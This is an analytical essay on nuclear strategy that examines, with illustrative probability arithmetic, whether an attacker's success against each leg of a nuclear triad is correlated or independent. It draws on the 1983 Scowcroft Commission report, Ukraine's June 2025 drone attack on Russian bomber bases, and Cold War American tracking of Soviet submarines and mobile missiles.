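# Correlated versus independent success across the legs of a nuclear disarming strike

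## What a disarming strike requires and how the odds combine

A disarming strike, which strategists also call a splendid first strike, is a nuclear first strike meant to leave the victim unable to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. The nuclear powers have shaped their arsenals largely around defeating such a strike, because each wants a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a first strike is suicidal as long as the other side keeps that ability.

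The United States, Russia and China each divide their nuclear weapons among land-based missiles, missile submarines and bombers. Together these form a triad, and each is called a leg. To disarm such a state, an attacker has to succeed against every leg in the same attack. If success against one leg does not change the chance of success against the others, the overall chance is the product of the chances for each leg, which soon becomes small. If one advance, say in AI-assisted sensing, would expose several legs at once, multiplying the separate chances understates the overall chance, possibly by a factor of thirty or more.

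Governments have a practical interest in whether successes against the different legs are closer to correlated or independent. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. In those studies, military researchers worry that American AI could make China's missiles easier to find and destroy.

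### How each leg survives

A land-based missile in a silo stands at a fixed spot that a rival can map in peacetime. The silo is hardened with enough concrete and steel that only a very close hit destroys the missile, and each extra silo requires the attacker to use at least one more accurate warhead. A mobile launcher, a heavy truck that carries and fires a nuclear missile, has little armour and relies on moving and hiding. Lalwani described launchers sheltering under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. The United States has no mobile launchers. On the same podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace attributed this to politics, saying Americans would not accept nuclear missiles on their highways.

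Submarines are hard to find because the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern boats are so quiet that, as Winter-Levy noted, they sometimes collide underwater. Staying hidden also makes them harder to communicate with. *The U.S. Nuclear Triad* (Lafleur 2020), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, lists connectivity among the weaknesses of submarines and the strengths of silo missiles.

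Bombers parked at an air base are easy targets. They survive by taking off before the incoming weapons arrive or by scattering to more airfields during a crisis. A government that trusts its warning sensors can also launch its silo missiles before the attack lands. Both legs therefore depend on warning in a way that submarines already at sea do not.

### The American, Russian and Chinese forces in 2026

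The estimates below are for January 2026 and come from Kristensen and Korda (2026), *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. For the United States and Russia, the rows for each leg count strategic warheads on missiles or at bomber bases. For China, they count warheads assigned to each leg, because China keeps nearly all of its warheads in storage.

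| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 | about 892 | 509 |
| Submarines | about 970 on 14 boats | about 704 on 13 boats | 72 on 6 boats |
| Bombers | about 300 | about 200 | 20 |
| Warheads deployed, all types | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| Total stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |

The United States keeps almost three-fifths of its deployed strategic warheads on submarines. According to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), eight to ten of the 14 submarines are usually at sea. Four or five of those are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas, and another four or five could reach full alert within hours or days. Each submarine carries about 90 warheads on average. The 400 land-based missiles, with one warhead each, are spread among 450 silos. Bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons, but since 2019 their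 crews have practised crisis dispersal to many smaller airfields.

Russia keeps about half of its deployed strategic warheads on land, in silos and on mobile launchers. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia's silo and submarine missiles could launch within minutes. They also count about 60 bombers, which normally have no nuclear weapons aboard. At any given time, one or two submarines of each of Russia's two classes are in maintenance, where they are much easier targets than on patrol.

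China's force is the most lopsided, with more than four-fifths of its warheads assigned to land-based missiles, including about 100 for a shorter-range missile that cannot reach the American mainland. Its bomber leg has 20 aircraft. Most of the warheads are kept in central and regional storage sites, apart from their launchers, although China has begun to hold some units at higher readiness during exercises and its submarines may carry live warheads on patrol. If one site holds warheads for more than one leg, success against those legs is correlated, because a single successful attack on the site weakens all of them. China is also building early-warning satellites and radars that would let it fire before an attack arrives. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the US Defense Department expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads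 by 2030.

All of these figures are less certain than they look. The New START treaty, under which the United States and Russia once exchanged official counts, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

Because of these imbalances, the hardest leg to destroy differs by country. It is presumably the submarines on patrol for the United States, and it may well be the mobile launchers for China. Britain is the limiting case. It has only submarines and keeps one at sea at a time, so there are no odds to multiply across legs, and a disarming strike depends on destroying that one submarine.

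### The product rule and its limits

Take some illustrative per-leg odds, meaning the probability that the attacker succeeds against one leg taken by itself: 0.8 against the land-based missiles, 0.9 against the bombers and 0.5 against the submarines. These are round numbers for the sake of the arithmetic and not estimates for any real force. Under independence, the condition in which success against one leg tells nothing about success against another, the joint odds are the product:

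0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36

An attacker who would probably disable each of the first two legs, and has an even chance of disabling the third, still fails almost two times in three.

Without the assumption of independence, the same per-leg odds are consistent with a range of joint odds. Out of 100 equally likely ways the attack could go, the attacker fails against the land-based missiles in 20, the bombers in 10 and the submarines in 50. The odds of succeeding against all three legs depend on how much those failures overlap.

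The attacker does best when the failures overlap completely. The 10 attacks that miss the bombers also miss the land-based missiles, and the 20 that miss the land-based missiles also miss the submarines. Only 50 attacks then include any failure, and the other 50 disarm the victim completely, so the joint probability is 0.5. It cannot be higher, because a disarming attack must destroy the submarines, and only 50 attacks do that.

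In the worst case, the failures never overlap, so they spoil 20 + 10 + 50 = 80 different attacks and leave 20 that succeed. The joint odds are then 0.2, and they cannot go lower, because 80 failures cannot spoil more than 80 attacks. In general, the joint odds lie between two limits, called the Fréchet bounds. The lower limit is the sum of the per-leg odds minus one less than the number of legs, here 2.2 − 2 = 0.2, or zero if the result is negative. The upper limit is the smallest of the per-leg odds, here 0.5.

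Correlation cannot raise the odds of destroying every leg above the odds of destroying the hardest one. If submarines remain hard to find, showing that AI will expose silos, launchers and bombers together does not show that a disarming strike is feasible. Correlation among those easier legs matters only once there is a case that the submarines can be destroyed too.

Dependence between the legs changes the joint odds by a larger factor when the per-leg odds are low. In the example, going from independence to the upper limit raises the joint odds from 0.36 to 0.5, a factor of about 1.4. If all three per-leg odds are 0.1 instead, the product is 0.001 and the upper limit is 0.1, a hundred times as much. Most people who think a disarming strike is unlikely today hold something closer to the second set of numbers, so the low joint odds they arrive at come mostly from assuming independence.

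The lower part of the range, from 0.2 to 0.36, reflects negative dependence, meaning that success against one leg makes success against another less likely. This can happen when an attack timed to catch one leg gives warning to another.

The odds against each leg also depend on how much effort the attacker can devote to it. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, warned, as quoted by Lafleur, that eliminating a leg would let an adversary concentrate its resources and attention on the remaining two. In the example, removing the bombers raises the joint odds only from 0.36 to 0.40 if the other odds stay fixed. If the extra effort raised the odds against the land-based missiles to 0.9 and against the submarines to 0.6, the joint odds would be 0.54. Even a leg that is easy to destroy can therefore protect the others by absorbing some of the attacker's effort,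 an effect the product rule alone does not show.

### One cause behind several legs

To judge where the true probability might lie between the bounds, one needs a reason why the legs would be destroyed together. The simplest is a common cause, a single fact or event that raises or lowers the odds of a successful strike against several legs at once.

Suppose a general capability, perhaps a very large AI lead, arrives with probability 0.1. If it arrives, the attacker beats each leg with probability 0.9. If it does not, the attacker beats each leg with probability 0.05. Within either situation the legs are independent. The odds against any one leg are then

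0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135

A forecaster who works out that figure for each leg and multiplies gets 0.135 × 0.135 × 0.135, or about 0.0025, which is one chance in 400. But the correct calculation multiplies inside each situation first and only then averages:

0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.073

A disarming strike therefore has about one chance in 14 of succeeding, roughly thirty times the figure obtained by multiplying the odds for each leg as if they were independent. Nearly all of that chance comes from the case in which the capability arrives, because without it the strike has one chance in 8,000.

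The same effect appears when the forecaster learns the results one leg at a time. At the start, the probability of success against any given leg is 0.135. If the strike succeeds against the first leg, the forecaster should think it two-thirds likely that the capability exists, and the probability of success against the second leg rises to about 0.62. After success against two legs, the probability for the third is about 0.88. Success against one leg is evidence about the others, so the outcomes are not independent.

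AI could raise the odds of a disarming strike through two effects that discussions tend to conflate. First, the possibility of the capability raises the odds of success against each leg from 0.05 to 0.135. If the legs stayed independent, this alone would raise the joint odds about twentyfold, from 0.000125 to 0.0025. Second, the same capability helps against all three legs, which raises the joint odds about thirtyfold again. Someone can accept the first effect and doubt the second, for example because they expect AI to help against each leg through separate advances that arrive at different times.

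The joint odds also depend on how strong the capability is. If it gives the attacker a 0.5 chance against each leg instead of 0.9, the joint odds are 0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9 × 0.05³, or about 0.013. That is still about fifteen times what multiplying the overall odds for each leg would give, but less than a fifth of the earlier answer. The drop is this large because the odds against each leg, though higher once the attacker has the capability, must still be multiplied together. At 0.5 per leg, an attacker with the capability defeats all three legs one time in eight. Even at 0.9 per leg it fails 27% of the time, and it would need about 0.97 per leg to reach 90% against the whole triad.

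The figure of 0.073 combines a forecaster's uncertainty about whether the attacker will have the capability with the chance of success in each case. No actual attack would have those odds, because the chance of success is 0.73 with the capability and close to zero without it. In this model, the correlation between the legs disappears once the forecaster knows which case applies, so whether the legs are correlated depends partly on what the forecaster already knows.

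This matters for attackers as well as forecasters. If a government considering a strike knew that its capability worked, it would face only the remaining 27% chance of failure, which it might reduce by assigning more weapons to each target. More weapons don't help if the capability doesn't work. Only evidence can reduce that uncertainty, and nobody can rehearse a strike against a rival's whole arsenal. Lalwani asked whether the president would believe someone who said that an AI system knew with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A leader who gives the system a 90% chance of being right must average the odds over two cases, one in which it is right and one in which it is wrong and the attack is a catastrophe for the attacker.

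### Five submarines

The same reasoning applies within a leg. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each of five submarines, close to the number of American boats on hard alert. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker sinks all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If they all depend on one detection method that works against either every boat or none, that probability rises to 90%.

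In both cases the expected number of survivors is half a boat. The distributions around that average look nothing alike.

| Outcome | Each boat a separate problem | One method for all |
|---|---|---|
| No boat survives | 59% | 90% |
| At least one survives | 41% | 10% |
| At least two survive | 8.1% | 10% |
| At least three survive | 0.9% | 10% |
| All five survive | 0.001% | 10% |

Using a single method against all five boats cuts the risk of missing at least one from 41% to 10%, but it raises the chance that all five survive from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. At the average American load of about 90 warheads per boat, five boats carry about 450.

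Which column a cautious attacker would prefer depends on how much retaliation it thinks it could bear. Winter-Levy argued that even one escaped submarine probably deprives the attacker of any meaningful victory. (He gave a figure of up to 200 warheads per boat, about twice the usual American load, but his argument holds at the lower number.) An attacker who agrees cares only about the chance of destroying every boat, shown in the first row, and should want its successes correlated. An attacker who could bear retaliation from one surviving boat but not from two is slightly better off if its successes are independent, and one who could bear retaliation from two is much better off. Correlation makes both complete success and complete failure more likely and the outcomes in between less likely, so it doesn't always help the attacker.

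The defender may also be able to cause complete failure. If the attacker relies on one method against every boat, a single unexpected countermeasure can save them all, whereas a defender facing five separate searches would have to defeat each of them.

Kristensen and Korda list 132 Chinese mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each launcher would destroy them all only about 27% of the time. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 132, it would need about a 99.92% chance against each. No plausible improvement in targeting launchers one by one would achieve that. A method that exposes them all together might, which is why anyone who takes a disarming strike seriously ends up arguing about common causes within a leg as well as between legs.

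### What counts as success

So far, a leg has counted as fallen only if nothing is left of it, which is too strict. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 400 silos, again independently. The chance that it destroys all 400 is about one in 800 million, but the chance that no more than 30 missiles survive is about 99%. The attacker's odds of success therefore depend heavily on whether 30 surviving missiles would be tolerable.

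The definition of a disarming strike allows for this, because it refers to retaliation with unacceptable damage. The strike succeeds if retaliation does less damage than the attacker is prepared to suffer, and estimates of that level have varied widely. In the 1950s the American journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter anyone but a madman, even an attacker with ten thousand missiles. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, answered in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958, published in Foreign Affairs the following year) that a modest civil defence could keep the damage from ten delivered bombs within tolerable limits. In a companion study, *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) asked whether a guarantee of "small damage" to Soviet cities would be enough to deter, and gave 10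 million dead as an example of small.

That last number seems very strange now, and it is hard to imagine a present-day leader finding it bearable in ordinary times. A leader who believes the other side is about to strike first might reason differently, because the alternative then looks like an even worse war. The tolerable level is a political judgement that changes with circumstances, and it can change the odds of success more than any improvement in sensors.

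The limit on how many warheads an attacker could bear also changes how the legs combine, because it applies to the total that arrives from all three. An attacker who could bear 20 warheads but leaves ten survivors in each leg has failed, despite doing well against each one, because 30 warheads could still arrive. Conversely, a very good result against the silos leaves room for a few survivors elsewhere. When the limit is close to zero, as Winter-Levy's argument implies, requiring success against every leg is a fair approximation. With a higher limit, one would have to add up the survivors across the legs.

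Retaliation takes more than surviving weapons. Wohlstetter's main contribution was to treat it as a series of obstacles, all of which a retaliating force has to clear. The force must operate stably in peacetime at a cost the country can afford, and it must survive the attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons must reach enemy territory with enough fuel, penetrate the active defences, and destroy their targets despite shelters, dispersal and evacuation. Wohlstetter had bombers mostly in mind, and fuel is a much smaller worry for a modern intercontinental missile, but a retaliating force must still clear every obstacle. A product rule now works against the victim, because a weapon that survives but never receives an order, or never gets through, does the attacker no harm.

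Wohlstetter used this to attack Rovere's example. He calculated that even with the ten bombers at ten separate, heavily protected sites, and allowing for unreliable and inaccurate missiles, the chance of one surviving such an attack would be "on the order of one in a million". A figure that small presumably comes from multiplying many separate chances of a miss, so the lesson of the five submarines applies to it, except that here a common cause could help the victim. If there were even a 1% chance of something going wrong for the whole salvo at once, such as a shared guidance fault or a warning that got the bombers into the air, the odds of survival would be about one in a hundred, ten thousand times higher.

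Wohlstetter would have replied that the attacker can judge such things better than the victim can. The attacker picks the moment, can watch how the victim's forces perform at each obstacle, and knows the accuracy of its own missiles. "It is important not to confuse our uncertainty with his," he wrote, criticising commentators who took comfort from outsiders' inability to work out how an attack would go. This is a sound warning for anyone using the common-cause model's figure of 0.073, which is an outsider's estimate. It has less force against the doubt Lalwani raised, because the attacker also cannot know in advance that an untried capability will work everywhere.

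The links in Wohlstetter's chain differ in how many legs they affect. Silos, submarines and bombers each face a different problem in surviving the attack. All three depend on the same decision to retaliate and the same network to carry the order, and all three face the attacker's civil defence as the last link. Active defences fall in between, because the attacker needs one kind against missiles and another against aircraft.

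Suppose that 100 warheads survive an attack. The order to fire reaches each warhead with probability 0.9. A warhead that is fired reaches enemy territory with probability 0.8, and then gets through the defences with probability 0.7. On average, about 50 get through. But if the order reaches either every warhead or none, the attacker would face about 56 warheads nine times in ten and none the tenth time, whichever legs the survivors came from.

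## The Scowcroft report of 1983 and the attack on Russian bombers in 2025

An attack timed to surprise one leg of a nuclear force can give another leg warning. The best-known argument of this kind dates from April 1983, when a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general and former national security adviser, advised President Reagan on America's land-based missiles. Many strategists feared that Soviet missiles could destroy nearly all of them in their silos. The *Report of the President's Commission on Strategic Forces* (1983) answered that silos and bomber bases protected each other, because no attack could be timed to surprise both. By contrast, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 reached several bases on the same day under one secret plan, but it threatened only one leg.

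### The fear for American silos

In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. Because one such missile can threaten several silos, an attacker can target all of an enemy's silos with only part of its force. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes how the programme alarmed Washington. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. A common assumption in the late 1970s was that it would soon be able to destroy about 90% of American land-based missiles with 210 of its own 1,400.

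Such an attack would not have fully disarmed the United States, because its submarines and many of its bombers would have survived. Strategists feared it because they thought only the land-based missiles could hit Soviet silos. Without those missiles, they argued, a president could retaliate only against cities, and would hesitate because the Soviet Union had kept enough missiles to destroy American cities in return. Advocates of new American missiles called the years before the new ones would arrive a "window of vulnerability".

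Officials spent years looking for a way to make the land-based missiles safe from attack on their own. One scheme would have hidden each missile among many shelters. Another would have packed the silos so closely that the first incoming warheads to explode would destroy the ones behind them. The commission concluded that demanding a single missile and a single kind of base that would do everything had made the problem "so complex as to be virtually insoluble", and it proposed judging the legs together instead.

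### Why one attack could not surprise both legs

The commission agreed that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only a portion of its land-based missiles. Its reply to the fear of such an attack depended on flight times. Soviet land-based missiles were accurate enough to destroy silos but took longer to arrive than missiles launched from submarines near the American coast. The submarine missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy silos, so their natural targets were bomber bases.

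A Soviet planner therefore had to choose between making the warheads arrive together and launching the missiles together.

For the warheads to arrive together, the submarines would have to wait to fire while the land-based missiles were in flight. The United States would detect those launches and order its alert bombers into the air within moments, and a very high proportion of them would escape.

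Launching everything together would catch more bombers on the ground. But warheads would then explode at the bomber bases "over a quarter of an hour" before others reached the silos. The president could fire the land-based missiles in that time without relying on sensors alone, because nuclear weapons would already have exploded on American soil. The commission called this a launch after attack, to distinguish it from a launch on warning, which could start a war over a false alarm.

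Suppose, purely for illustration, that each leg falls with probability 0.8 under the timing that suits the attacker and 0.3 under the other.

| Soviet plan | Silos fall | Bombers fall | Both fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads arrive together | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Missiles launch together | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

An analyst who studied each leg separately, and assumed the best attack against each, would multiply 0.8 by 0.8 and get 0.64. That is more than two and a half times too high. The multiplication is fine, but no single attack has a 0.8 chance against both legs. (If one did, both legs would fall at least 60% of the time, by the lower Fréchet bound.)

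Most of the drop from 0.64 to 0.24 therefore comes from the attacker having to choose. Success against one leg is negatively dependent on success against the other, in the strict sense, when an observer doesn't know which plan the attacker has picked. If the two plans are equally likely, each leg falls with probability 0.55. Multiplying gives 0.30, but the true joint probability is still 0.24. Learning that the silos had fallen would suggest that the attacker had timed the strike for silos, and would lower the probability that the bombers had also fallen from 0.55 to about 0.44. A common cause would have the opposite effect, because success against one leg would make success against the others more likely.

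The 0.3 for silos also depends on a guess about whether the president would launch the missiles before they are hit. Suppose the attacker has a 0.8 chance of destroying the missiles if they stay in their silos and achieves nothing if the president has already launched them. Then 0.3 implies that the president launches about five times in eight. If the president would launch only one time in four, the attacker's chance against the silos rises to 0.6, and the joint probability doubles to 0.48. The commission did not claim to know what a president would do. It wrote that the Soviets "should have no confidence that we would refrain", and that doubt may be enough to deter them, since they would have to decide whether to attack without knowing how the president would respond.

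The commission analyzed only the two extreme timings. An attacker could also delay the submarine missiles by half the interval. If the probabilities changed linearly with the delay, the probability of destroying each leg would be 0.55, and the probability of destroying both would rise to 0.30. If most bombers could escape in the first few minutes, an intermediate delay would work worse than either extreme, because even a short delay would let them get away while still leaving the president some time to launch the missiles.

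This argument let the commission recommend putting 100 MX missiles, a large new type with multiple warheads, into the silos that it thought the Soviet Union could destroy. Podvig credits the report with ending the debate about the window of vulnerability. A footnote in the report gives one exception, a massive surprise attack on the silo fields with no early explosions at the bomber bases. The bombers would then escape, but the president would have to launch the missiles on warning alone or probably lose them. So the argument shows that one of the two legs should survive, though not necessarily the missiles in silos.

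### Objections to the commission's case

The commission also gave a broader reason for keeping three legs: to hedge against the failure of any one. Officials had relied on the silos when they doubted that the bombers would survive, and now that they doubted the silos, they could rely on submarines and bombers. This hedge works if the legs become vulnerable at different times, so that a government can repair one while relying on the others. It would fail if an advance made all three vulnerable within a few years.

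The report conceded that the triad was "in part the result of an historical evolution". *The End of Overkill?* (Friedman, Preble and Fay, 2013), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues more bluntly that the triad grew out of competition between the Air Force and the Navy, and that the strategic arguments came later. President Eisenhower's defence policy relied on nuclear bombers, and the Air Force's share of the military budget rose from 33% to 45% during the 1950s. The Navy wanted a nuclear mission of its own and got one with the Polaris missile submarine. One admiral argued in internal memos that submarines should largely replace the bomber force. Once budgets settled in the 1960s, the services stopped criticising each other's weapons and began defending all three legs. Air Force leaders started using the word "triad" only in the early 1970s, apparently to help explain why the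 country still needed manned bombers.

If this history is right, nobody designed the legs to protect each other. But a Soviet planner would face the conflict over timing however the legs came about, and Friedman and colleagues themselves call the argument based on it more credible than earlier arguments for the triad. Their better objection is that it leaves out the submarines. If the attacker has a 2% chance of defeating the submarines at sea, the chance of defeating all three legs is about 0.5% with the timing conflict and 1.3% without it. A disarming strike would almost certainly fail either way, so the mutual protection of silos and bombers matters only if the submarines are vulnerable.

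The case for relying on submarines alone depends on whether they could become easier to find. After the Cold War, according to Friedman and colleagues, the General Accounting Office found that American submarines were even harder to detect than intelligence assessments had assumed. The Scowcroft Commission also expected submarines to stay safe for a long time, but it wanted insurance against a breakthrough in detecting them. The Cato paper proposes putting the whole arsenal on submarines, which would save roughly $20 billion a year, and says there would be time to adjust if the threat changed. That assumes the United States would learn of a breakthrough before a rival could use it, though the rival would have every reason to hide it.

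Podvig disputes the premise, shared by the commission and the people it was trying to reassure, that Soviet missiles could by then destroy American silos. American intelligence estimated that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s had an accuracy of 220 to 280 metres, meaning that half the warheads would land within that distance of the target. Podvig found Soviet test records showing a figure of about 400 metres. By his calculation, the Soviet ability to destroy silos in 1991 barely matched what American intelligence had said it was a decade earlier. He also found that the Soviet programme had concentrated on surviving an attack, through harder silos, mobile launchers and better warning.

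An error in estimating accuracy applies to every silo, so it changes the chance of destroying the whole leg. If the true chance of destroying the silos were half the table's figure under either timing, each plan would have a 0.12 probability of success. The timing conflict did protect the silos, but they were in less danger than the commission believed.

This was at least the third such scare. Friedman and colleagues describe a "bomber gap" in the mid-1950s and a "missile gap" a few years later, and American reconnaissance eventually disproved both. By the start of the Kennedy administration, government analysts judged that an American disarming strike on the Soviet Union would probably work.

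### What would weaken the argument

The timing conflict exists only while the attacker's fast missiles are inaccurate and its accurate ones are slow. The commission expected submarine missiles to become accurate enough to threaten silos in the 1990s, and it warned that silos might not remain reasonably survivable beyond the end of the century, even with help from the other legs. American submarine missiles reached that accuracy roughly on schedule. The Trident II, deployed at the end of the Cold War, was as accurate as the MX, according to Friedman and colleagues. An attacker with such missiles can fire at silos and bomber bases together and hit both early, which returns the joint odds in the example to 0.64.

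Late warning has a similar effect. If sensors miss the first launches, or the order to take off comes ten minutes late, the bombers will still be on the ground when the warheads arrive together. The attacker can then choose the best timing for destroying the silos and be only slightly less effective against the bombers.

Warning does not help bombers that aren't ready to take off. The commission wrote about bombers on alert, but American bombers today normally carry no nuclear weapons. A surprise attack in peacetime could catch most of them whichever way the attacker timed its strikes, so their protection now depends on a crisis beforehand that gives crews time to arm and disperse them.

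Finally, an attacker might avoid flight time altogether by striking from close to the base. Ukraine did this to Russia in 2025, although with small conventional drones and for a much more limited purpose.

### Ukraine's attack of 1 June 2025

The Security Service of Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and released them from trucks near air bases. According to *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defence intelligence company Janes, the operation took 18 months to plan and, by Ukraine's count, used 117 drones. The targeted bases were Olenya in the Arctic, Belaya in Siberia, Ukrainka in the Far East, and Dyagilevo and Ivanovo in western Russia.

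The attack on Ukrainka failed when the munitions exploded on the way there. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, Russia's defence ministry said it had repelled the attacks in three of the five regions, and acknowledged damage to aircraft only in Murmansk and Irkutsk, where the Olenya and Belaya bases are. The independent evidence is mostly consistent with this account. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) reports that every aircraft confirmed destroyed was at one of those two bases.

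Ukraine initially claimed to have attacked 41 targets. Using video and satellite images, Janes counted 12 aircraft destroyed, namely seven Tu-95 heavy bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport plane. It listed two more as damaged and eight as possibly damaged, which makes 22 at most, little more than half of Ukraine's figure. Other counts come out close to a dozen:

- OSW's *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (2025), from a Warsaw research centre, confirmed 12 bombers destroyed or damaged.
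- In RUSI's *How Ukraine pulled off an audacious attack deep inside Russia* (2025), the British analyst Justin Bronk put the number of bombers destroyed at 12.
- American officials believed the total was around ten, according to a Reuters report that Liang cites.

The Tu-95s were the only aircraft destroyed that belonged to Russia's intercontinental nuclear force. Kristensen and colleagues also count seven Tu-95s lost and estimate that about 60 heavy bombers remain, so the attack destroyed roughly a tenth of the bomber leg.

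Success at all five bases depended on keeping the same operation secret. If Russian security services had found one truck in time, they could have searched for the others and moved the aircraft. The bases also shared a weakness that Russia itself had created. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, explains that only four airfields were suitable as permanent homes for the heavy bombers, and that Russia had built no shelters for the aircraft. Some of the bombers had moved to Olenya and Belaya to escape earlier drone attacks on another base, Engels.

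Even so, the results differed from base to base. If each base had an independent two-in-five chance of suffering confirmed losses given that the plan stayed secret, all five would suffer them only about one time in a hundred. Five bases are far too few to estimate that chance, but the example shows how much local luck can matter even when every success depends on the same secret.

A small drone can wreck an aircraft parked in the open, but it cannot break into a missile silo or find a submerged submarine. If Russia had lost all its bombers, it would still have had almost nine-tenths of its deployed strategic warheads. Ukraine may not have destroyed any nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think that the warheads kept at bomber bases are at Engels, which was not among the targets, and at Ukrainka, where the attack failed.

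Starchak warns that similar operations could target submarines in port and missile systems whose coordinates are known. Secrecy would then be a common cause of success across legs, but only against the parts of each leg that stay in a known place, which excludes submarines already on patrol. After the first explosions, Russia would presumably send out whatever could still move.

The attack is weak evidence about a disarming strike for other reasons too. It was part of a conventional war, used conventional weapons, and was not an attempt to disarm Russia. Russia used these bombers to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine, and Starchak argues that they had in practice become conventional weapons, which helps explain why Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The bombers were not on nuclear alert, and he doubts that Russia's early warning is good enough to keep them on alert. Russia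 might have reacted very differently to an attack that looked like the start of an American first strike. Its published doctrine, as Kristensen and colleagues summarise it, allows it to use nuclear weapons after an attack on military infrastructure that would disrupt its nuclear response.

AI had a supporting role. According to Janes, the Ukrainian service said publicly that some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route under AI guidance. OSW called it the first mass deployment of such weapons. The AI helped drones reach targets that Ukraine had already designated, which is much easier than finding hidden ones.

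The lack of warning matters more to the commission's argument than the AI does. Alert bombers could escape a missile attack because missiles take time to arrive, but a drone released beside the base leaves them almost no time. If an attacker struck the bombers this way just as its missiles reached the silos, the drone attack would come too late to warn the silo crews, and detecting the missiles in flight might not save the bombers. The plan would have to stay secret until that moment and work at nearly every bomber base, whereas Ukraine's attack had confirmed successes at two bases out of five.

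Russia has since spread its Tu-160s, the newer of its two heavy bombers, over several bases. But Kristensen and colleagues report that satellite images show a large majority of the Tu-95s at Ukrainka. One successful attack there could now destroy most of the Tu-95 fleet. The base escaped attack in June 2025 only because the munitions intended for it blew up on the road.

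## American tracking of Soviet submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines at sea and mobile launchers survive by hiding, unlike bomber bases and silos, which are fixed. During the Cold War the United States tried to find Soviet submarines and mobile launchers, and its record is the best historical test of whether success against one hidden leg carries over to another. Some success did carry over, because intercepted communications and long study of Soviet habits helped against both. But the tools that mattered most against submarines were useless on land, and Soviet submarines were already becoming harder to find when the first Soviet intercontinental mobile missiles appeared.

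The main study, *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015), argues that American intelligence on hidden Soviet weapons was far better than most experts believed. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, both political scientists, drew on declassified official histories, a presidential directive, naval officers' recollections and their own reasoning about what the technology could do. They take no position on whether an American first strike would ever have worked, since it would have required more than finding the targets.

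### Following the submarines

Early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to cross much of the Atlantic before they could threaten the United States, and most passed through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain on the way. The US Navy laid SOSUS, a network of microphones, on the seabed to pick up sound that a layer of the deep ocean carries for hundreds of miles. SOSUS gave only a rough position, so patrol aircraft and quiet American attack submarines then searched the area. An attack submarine could sometimes follow a Soviet boat for its whole patrol. The late 1960s and early 1970s became known as the American submarine force's "happy time". In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with the boats they were following at least three times.

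The boldest claim about these years comes from Green's later book, *The Revolution that Failed*, in which a former senior intelligence official said of the 1970s that "we could have taken out the entire deployed" fleet of Soviet missile submarines "on a signal". The historian Marc Trachtenberg highlighted the remark in *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of the book.

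The Soviet Union usually kept 80 to 90% of its missile submarines in port, so roughly 7 to 13 of a fleet of about 65 were deployed at sea, where they had to be tracked. Destroying the submarines in port was a separate problem, more like attacking an air base, and an attacker had to do it before they sailed.

From 1973 the Soviet Union deployed Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from Soviet home waters. These boats no longer had to pass the American listening lines, and the shallow seas where many of them patrolled lacked the deep layer that carries sound over long distances. The U.S. Navy responded by towing long strings of microphones behind ships, developing sensors it could lay quickly, and sending attack submarines to wait near Soviet ports.

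Some officers thought the tracking of Soviet submarines worked. Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, quote Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s and recalled that he knew where each Soviet submarine was and felt able to do "something quite serious" to the missile submarines at very short notice. Jeremiah was well placed to know, but he was describing his own command's success about 15 years later, and he did not claim that he could have sunk every boat.

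### Looking for mobile missiles

The Soviet Union deployed its first road-mobile intercontinental missile, the SS-25, in 1985, and developed a rail-mobile one, the SS-24, around the same time. In July 1985 an American presidential directive ordered the urgent development of a way to attack mobile targets. According to a declassified history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the standard was the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the mobile force.

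Even if the United States had met this goal, 25 to 50 of every 100 mobile missiles could have survived. Destroying the rest might have reduced the damage from a Soviet attack, but it would not have disarmed the land-based leg.

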